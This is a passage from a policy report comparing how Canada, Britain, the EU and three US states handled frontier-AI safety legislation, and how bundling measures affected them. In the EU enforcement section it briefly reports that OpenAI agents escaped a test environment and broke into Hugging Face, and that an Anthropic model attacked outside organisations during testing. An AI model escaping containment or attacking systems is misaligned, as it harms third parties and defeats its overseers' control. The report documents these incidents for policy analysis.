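The New Democratic Party, a smaller party on the left, asked for separate votes on the AI and privacy parts. The Speaker agreed in November 2022, and members approved both parts in principle the following April. But both stayed in one bill and went to the same committee, so neither could move ahead of the other.

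Witnesses disagreed about whether to pass AIDA. Jim Balsillie, the former co-head of BlackBerry, and several civil-society groups wanted the government to withdraw the bill and start again. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and one of the best-known voices on catastrophic risk, urged the committee to pass it quickly. He was in effect choosing a flawed law now over a better one later, the choice that the expected-strength formula describes.

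The committee finished hearing witnesses in February 2024 and began going through the bill clause by clause on 8 April, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*. It started with the privacy act. The Liberals lacked a majority, and opposition members wanted to drop the tribunal, but the government was determined to keep it. The committee paused its work on 29 May and met once more in September. In November it put off the study until at least February 2025, before it had reached AIDA, the last of the bill's three parts.

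On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued at his request, which ended the session and killed the bills that had not passed, including C-27. Matt Hatfield, who runs the campaign group OpenMedia, considered C-27 the biggest mess the government left behind, according to The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025).

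### Did bundling kill the Canadian bill?

The same prorogation ended bills unrelated to AIDA. One was C-63, a bill on online harms that Mondaq's *Prorogation's digital impact* describes as the government's second attempt. C-63 had also combined two subjects, child safety on online platforms and tougher penalties for hate crimes. The justice minister agreed to split it in December 2024, too late to help. The prorogation also ended C-26, a cybersecurity bill that both chambers had passed and that needed only the Commons' approval of a small Senate correction.

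A dispute over government documents had also blocked nearly all business in the Commons since late September 2024. Even if the committee had finished C-27 that autumn, the bill would probably have gone no further. To become law, it needed to leave the committee by about spring 2024, and it still had to pass the Senate.

The political crisis therefore explains why the bill died in January 2025, but not why it was still in committee after 31 months. Bundling probably caused some of the delay. Members had to hear evidence on two large subjects, and the minister's rewrite of AIDA took up much of autumn 2023. After that, the privacy half delayed the AI half because the dispute over the tribunal came up first.

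Bill C-11, an earlier version of the privacy reform introduced in November 2020, proposed a privacy act and a tribunal but no AI act. It died when Trudeau called an election in August 2021, before any committee had studied it. Privacy reform could evidently fail without an AI act attached, although C-11 had only nine months to pass.

A separate AI bill would have avoided the argument over the tribunal. But it would still have left a definition to later regulations and faced many critics who felt shut out, and those problems alone could have stalled it. Within C-27, bundling most clearly harmed the privacy act and the tribunal, which ministers had already prepared once and which had to wait for the less finished AI act.

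The next government separated AI regulation from privacy reform. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would not bring AIDA back as it stood and favoured lighter regulation, with privacy reform to come first. In June 2025 the government reintroduced the cybersecurity bill as C-8. Unlike AIDA, that bill had nearly passed and had a text that most parties could accept.

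### Britain's short bill and its first delay

Britain's Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Deniston, Edwards and Bond report in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. This wording did not commit them to a particular bill or date.

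The planned bill was short and would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit them for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. Companies already let the institute test some models voluntarily, so the main change would have been that they could no longer refuse. Unlike AIDA, the bill was a narrow catastrophic-risk measure that did not cover hiring software or biased results.

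Ministers had hoped to publish the bill around the end of 2024. By February 2025, British newspapers were reporting that ministers had delayed it to align with President Trump's new administration, which opposed strict AI rules. That same month, Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

### The copyright fight in the data bill

Meanwhile, Parliament had begun to argue about AI through a different bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity checks, the sharing of customer data and a map of underground pipes and cables. Westminster's rules require amendments to fall within a bill's scope, and this bill was broad enough to allow amendments on how AI companies use copyrighted material.

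In December 2024, ministers consulted on a plan that would have let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The plan alarmed musicians, authors and film-makers. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed requiring the companies to disclose which works they had used. The Lords backed her proposal by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025.

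The Commons removed the amendment, and the Lords restored a version of it three more times, each time by a margin of more than 100 votes. The Lords cannot normally resist an elected majority indefinitely, and they gave way in June. The dispute delayed the bill by a few weeks, and it became law on 19 June with its main contents intact.

Kidron's side got a promise of further work. Matheson's *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill passes the Lords despite AI concerns* (2025) explains that the act required a progress report within six months and a report on copyright and AI within nine. Matheson's lawyers thought the government had "kicked the can down the road". Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* was more positive, describing "stepping stones towards potential reform".

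### One bill for safety and copyright

While the two chambers were still arguing, ministers changed their plan for the AI bill. The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* reported in June 2025 that ministers now wanted one "bumper bill" covering AI safety and copyright, and that this would delay regulation by at least a year.

Labour had enough votes in the Commons to require developers to hand over their models for testing without other parties' support, whereas the American sponsors had to find 60 senators. A bill that combined testing with copyright might have reduced opposition in the Lords and from the creative industries. It might also have saved parliamentary time, since peers who had attached copyright to a data bill would surely have tried to attach it to an AI bill. A narrow bill might have kept such amendments out of scope, but a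 testing requirement could have prompted one about the material used to train the models.

Combining the two measures meant that the testing duty, the easier one, had to wait for copyright. The duty would have affected a handful of companies, most of which already cooperated with the institute. Copyright set two large industries against each other, and ministers had just shown that they had no settlement to offer. The statutory report was not due until March 2026, so a combined bill was very unlikely before then.

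In March 2026 the government again postponed its decision on copyright. The King's Speech of 13 May announced 37 bills but mentioned no further regulation of AI, on safety or on copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). The speech included a bill to let businesses test new AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that ministers had spread digital policy across many bills instead of a few with obvious titles. The earlier short testing bill had still not been introduced after almost two years.

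Copyright then became an argument against legislating. By the autumn, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and reports of AI agents attacking government systems abroad had increased the pressure for a bill. Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

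John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed works risks a lawsuit from their owners, but is probably not committing a crime. Copyright law also has little effect on models trained outside Britain. Getty Images dropped its claim over Stability AI's training of an image generator because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Nearly all the models that worry British officials come from American and Chinese companies, and a copyright claim does not help the government judge whether such a model is dangerous.

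### A clause in the cybersecurity bill

Parliament did have a suitable bill in progress, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security and reporting duties for essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed an amendment that would have required incident reports to state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

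The government took up a similar idea eight months later. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including the reporting of near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defined loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. A week later the government tabled an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to later regulations.

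Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read far more into the clause. She argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. She complained that ministers had added it at the last stage where members could make substantial changes, with perhaps one day for debate. If her reading is right, the clause came closer to Labour's original testing duty than anything else the government had put before Parliament.

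The 2024 plan applied to developers because their models were powerful, whereas the cyber bill, by Smith's account, would cover a developer as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company uses its model. A dangerous model that no essential service relied on could fall outside the bill. Like AIDA, the cyber bill relies on later regulations, although it had progressed much further than C-27 ever did. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

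*Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of a legal right of access to models, the lack of compulsory incident reporting and the lack of any power to halt a release. It also called for a digital rights framework and better routes to compensation. One bill covering all of this would be much broader than the one Labour first planned, but the committee asked for a strategy showing how several laws would fit together.

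### Copyright or Washington?

Copyright cannot explain the first British delay. Ministers were already holding back the short bill in February 2025, before the worst of the fight in the Lords and months before they planned a combined bill. Copyright also does not explain why they did not return to the short bill in May 2026. By then they had postponed copyright, the harder subject, and could have kept the testing duty without it.

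The wish to stay close to Washington fits both dates, and it grew more specific over time. In 2025 the main worry was offending the Trump administration and putting off investors. By October 2026 Narayan was telling Parliament that officials had been working with American companies and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to models. Two objections to regulation were unrelated to copyright. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models tested before release because Britain might lose access to the best models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator were created.

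Copyright probably mattered most between June 2025 and March 2026, when it gave already reluctant ministers a respectable reason to wait and tied the testing duty to a decision with a later deadline. A determined government could have used its own majority to pass the short bill in that period. But a minister who wanted to revive the bill would have had a harder time after his colleagues had promised artists and publishers that the next AI bill would also address their concerns.

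The fear of losing access has some basis, but it is hard to say how much a law would add to the risk. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no AI law at the time, so something else must explain its 7%. The four-point gap with the EU is a rough upper estimate of the effect of European-style AI rules, since the EU also has stricter rules on data and competition. A short testing duty would presumably affect fewer releases, unless the US government retaliated, a risk that release figures can't measure. Liam Byrne, the Labour member who chairs the business committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

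## Systemic-risk duties in the EU AI Act and its later amendment

The European Union enacted AI safety duties in its 2024 AI Act, while Canada and Britain were failing to pass any. The Act began as a product-safety law with no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers later added those duties, and with them the catastrophic-risk provision, to a bill that was already advancing for other reasons.

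### How model duties entered the bill

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must then agree on a text. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required transparency for some others.

Under the Commission's proposal, a company that sold a hiring tool would have been responsible for it, much as a manufacturer is responsible for its product. The company that supplied the underlying model would only have had to cooperate, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the 2023 deal. The Commission was thinking mainly of models that each did one job, such as classifying images.

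France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed a separate title for general-purpose AI. That December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers agreed on a version that extended some high-risk requirements to such systems but left the details to a later measure. Developers could have avoided these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

Parliament moved more slowly than the Council, which gave its members time to react. If it had moved as fast, the Act might well have passed without serious duties for model developers. In June 2023, members voted to impose duties on developers of all foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. These developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. Developers of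 generative models would also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted data they trained on.

### Three governments object

France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against these rules on 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the final talks. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Under their proposal, companies would publish data sheets on their models and could face penalties only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, which was also the logic of the original bill.

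France and Germany each had an AI company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the talks, told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that Mistral had shaped the French government's position through a co-founder who was a former minister and had direct access to President Macron. Bertuzzi thought lobbying by these national companies worked better than lobbying by the American tech giants, whose opposition to a measure tended to unite politicians behind it.

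Under the Council's voting rules, four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had almost half the population, so they needed only one ally. The Commission offered a compromise that kept stricter rules for the most powerful models, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought it weakened regulation overall.

### The December package

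Negotiators met on 6 December 2023 and finished late on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks. They had to settle rules for foundation models, copyright disclosure and police use of biometric technology, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits.

Negotiators dealt with foundation models in the 22-hour first session. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes a result close to the Commission's compromise. All developers would have to publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models would have further safety duties. The three governments got the codes they wanted, but as a supplement to binding rules. Copyright disclosure became part of the basic tier of model rules, and the safety duties did not have to wait, as they later did in Britain, for a broader settlement between artists and AI companies.

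Negotiators did not settle the police use of biometrics until the last day of talks. Parliament wanted to ban live face recognition in public places, while governments wanted to keep it for serious crime and terrorism. The deal banned it in principle but let police use it for narrow purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing an attack.

Parliament got model rules and governments got exceptions for the police, but the public record suggests that these were separate compromises rather than a trade. Neither Agence Europe nor Bertuzzi describes a trade, and the order of events is weak evidence against a direct swap. The Council's Spanish chair had also put the two subjects to national ambassadors separately, a week apart, according to IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text* (2023). A tacit trade is still possible, because the agreement on models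 was provisional until the whole text was settled, and either side could have reopened it if the talks on policing went badly.

Bundling had a clearer effect after the talks ended. Several governments disliked the model rules and discussed reopening them, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. They decided against it, and Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. Removing the model rules at that stage would have put the rest of the Act at risk, including the police exceptions the governments had just won. If a separate law had covered foundation models, France, Germany and Italy could have opposed it without that risk, and they might have found a fourth government to help block it.

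### What the rules require

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The first requires every developer to document its model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The second covers models with "systemic risk" and is the Act's nearest equivalent to the catastrophic-risk provisions in American laws.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. The usual estimate multiplies the computers' speed by the time they ran. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days.

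Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. Any fixed number becomes less useful as developers learn to get more from less computing, so the Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because the model has many users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

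A developer in the second tier has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

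The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", so it could cover biased outputs as well as help with building weapons. On its own, the Act does not specify how much effort a developer should spend on each.

### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies, governments and campaign groups commented on it. Yoshua Bengio, the researcher who had urged Canada to pass its AI bill, helped lead the safety work.

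The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It brings the broad definition of that risk closer to catastrophic risk by naming four dangers that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people.

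Developers that sign the chapter must write a safety framework and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they must give the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. They must normally also have outside evaluators test it, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. They have two days to file a first report on a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

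Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's duties. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after France and Germany had fought the rules partly on their behalf. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

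### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, followed on 19 November. Nearly all of it concerned the AI Act, which made it narrower than most omnibus bills. The Commission put its changes to privacy and data law in a separate proposal, so the AI changes did not have to wait for them the way AIDA had waited for Canada's privacy reform.

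Parliament and the Council faced a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would begin to apply unless they acted. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had hoped to agree in April, but a dispute over AI in products such as machinery delayed them. They reached a deal in May. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

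| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
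| Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The ban on sexual images was not in the Commission's proposal. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, causing an outcry across Europe. Spain pushed for a ban in the Council, and Slovenia supported it but warned against duplicating existing law, according to the governments' comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

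The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems designed to make such material and to systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards, which could include a general chatbot.

This addition had little to do with simplification, but it does not seem to have delayed the law. It may have helped, since members who were uneasy about weakening the Act could point to a new protection. A dispute over machinery, which was closer to the bill's purpose, did cause a delay. Machinery makers won an exemption from most of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

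The omnibus left the systemic-risk threshold and duties unchanged, but it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal force across the EU. The Commission must still judge whether the code is adequate, and companies can still use an adequate code to show that they comply.

The amendment weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore slightly too generous in concluding that "nothing already in force was rolled back".

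The AI Office now also supervises most AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these products it can inspect premises and impose daily penalties. Under the law, the office should have adequate resources, but the EU's budget process determines the amount. When the office's powers over models began, the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

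### The first test of enforcement

The Commission's power to enforce the model duties began on 2 August 2026, just after two serious incidents. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

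The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the Commission was asking for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

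Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened none and said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. But a product-safety law mainly governs what companies put on the market, and a model can escape before anyone sells it. The original bill's focus on products may therefore have left a gap in the risk provision added to it. A separate law might have had the same gap, since the EU would probably have based it on the same treaty power over the internal market.

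### Why the duties lasted

The systemic-risk duties survived two attempts to weaken or delay them, apparently for different reasons. In 2023 they benefited from being part of a larger law that governments did not want to lose. In 2026 it helped that they were already in force. Their opponents would have had to persuade the Commission to propose a change and then get it through both Parliament and the Council, without the deadline that helped opponents of the high-risk rules.

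The code of practice also helped the model duties avoid a similar delay. The official reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that standards and national regulators were not ready. That reason did not apply to the model duties, because the code had been available since July 2025 and most leading developers had signed it.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the systemic-risk duties affect "a small number of players". The high-risk rules reach banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers in every member state, so they have many more domestic opponents. But a few companies can still lobby effectively, as Mistral did in 2023. The small number of companies affected probably mattered less than the fact that most of those in the upper tier were American and that Europe's best-known developer had already signed the code.

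The Commission had its own reason to keep the duties, since it alone enforces them. Its proposed omnibus expanded the AI Office's role while postponing rules that national authorities would mostly enforce. This interest can explain the Commission's proposal, but not why Parliament and the Council agreed. The Commission had also been willing to weaken the rules for AI models in November 2023 to save the Act.

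The duties may also have survived because they require so little of developers. Parliament's 2023 version covered every foundation model and required independent experts, while the enacted safety duties cover only the top tier and let developers do most of the assessment themselves. Under the code, developers also set the level of risk they will accept. In an open letter, The Future Society and other campaign groups warn that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

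This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Many of the high-risk rules also rely on companies assessing themselves, yet lawmakers delayed those rules. The Commission can also enforce the model duties by ordering a company to withdraw a model, which is a serious threat if it is willing to do so. So far it has only asked questions, and companies have had little reason to push for the repeal of duties that burden them so little. A large fine or a withdrawal order would give them a reason to do so.

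## Narrow frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU enacted its systemic-risk duties as part of a much larger act. By contrast, the laws that California, New York and Illinois adopted between September 2025 and July 2026 deal almost entirely with catastrophic AI risk, so they are the closest thing to a comparison group for the bundled bills. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

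### SB 1047 and its two additions

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the AI-law database AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and it would have let the attorney general sue developers for damages.

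Two parts of the bill went beyond developers' own safety. One would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers were. This served the bill's main purpose, since it would have helped the state find out who was training powerful models. The other would have had the state plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford their own. CalCompute was closer to an unrelated goal, and it had its own supporters. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement from Economic Security California Action, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, gave access to the cluster as much prominence as the safety rules.

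Both additions were in the bill by 20 March 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that the Senate then passed the bill 32–1. By late August, AI companies and investors had campaigned against the bill, Wiener had weakened it, and the votes were closer, at 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. The two additions are unlikely to explain the opposition that grew over the summer, since the Senate had accepted them almost unanimously in the spring.

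Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this approach could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He mentioned the duties on computing providers only when summarising the bill and did not mention CalCompute.

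Newsom's later approval of SB 53 casts some doubt on these reasons. He signed that bill, also by Wiener, a year after the veto, even though it too singles out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where they are used. SB 53 kept CalCompute, so the cluster was evidently not the obstacle. But it dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the larger penalties. It also dropped the duties on computing providers, so comparing the two bills can't isolate the effect of those duties. The most likely explanation for the veto is that SB 1047 demanded too much of developers, regardless of its other provisions.

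### What SB 53 kept

California's SB 53 contains the framework and reporting duties common to all three state laws and also protects whistleblowers. The legislature gave it final approval in September 2025, with 59 votes in favour in the Assembly (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)) and a vote of 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

CalCompute survived only as a plan. The law sets up a consortium to design the cluster, but only if the legislature funds it. The safety duties took effect in January 2026 and did not depend on funding. The cluster may still have helped the bill politically. Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, according to the legislature's analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The Office of the Governor of California (2025) promoted CalCompute as the law's contribution to innovation, which gave Newsom something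 to offer people worried that regulation would hold back the industry.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost provisions at two stages. An early version published by the New York State Senate required annual audits and protected employees who reported dangers. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, dropped both provisions before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The text that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

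Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace nearly all of the RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it early the next year, which gives them more influence over the text than if they could only sign or veto it. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

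The legislators won back some of their text. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, instead of the 15 days Hochul had wanted. Developers must report an incident when they reasonably believe it has happened. The legislators also got a new state office to oversee the law, but they lost the release ban and a threshold based on computing costs that would have covered start-ups and Chinese companies with little revenue.

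The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large developers for the cost of running the new office. Illinois later adopted a similar charge. This should make both states' oversight less dependent on general tax revenue than the US Chemical Safety Board, whose budget the White House has repeatedly tried to eliminate.

### Illinois and the return of audits

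Illinois moved much faster. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to replace its text. The Senate passed the new bill 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

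The law's main advance is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates of the earlier state laws had sought this requirement without success. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

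The audit has limits, though. The developer picks the auditor, and Illinois has no licensing system for auditors like the one in the US House draft. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and reviews its internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A developer can face a penalty for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not for an unfavorable audit report alone.

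The table shows how the duties changed from one text to the next.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for main duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
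| Safety framework | Yes, plus the ability to shut models down | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more detail | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million each | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
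| What the attorney general can seek | Penalties, damages, court orders | Penalties | Penalties, court orders | Penalties | Penalties |

Across the three enacted laws, reporting got faster and Illinois restored audits, but none restored the release ban. Penalties also stayed low. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, whereas EU fines can reach 3%.

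### The Illinois bill with child safety

Illinois also considered a broader bill, which allows an unusually close comparison between a combined measure and a narrow one. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* covered both catastrophic risk and the safety of minors who use chatbots. It would have required companies with large chatbots to publish a child-protection plan and report any death or injury of a child caused by a chatbot. It would also have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

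Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the combined measure in the House, and Edly-Allen had a Senate version. She dropped hers in favour of SB 315 after negotiations with companies and other interested groups, according to Moore's *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (2026). She attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. Didech then became SB 315's chief House sponsor.

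SB 315 left out the release ban as well as the child-safety provisions, and Moore does not report which part of the combined bill crossed a red line, so it is unclear whether child safety was holding the risk measure back. Anthropic supported the combined bill, so at least one leading developer could accept child-safety and catastrophic-risk provisions together. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315. The narrow bill was stricter in one respect, since it cut the deadline for reporting catastrophic-risk incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

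Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would have helped developers more directly by shielding them from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol. Cunningham later co-sponsored SB 315, which contains no such shield. Like the other two state laws, SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, but it does not change their existing rights.

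### Where the other AI goals went

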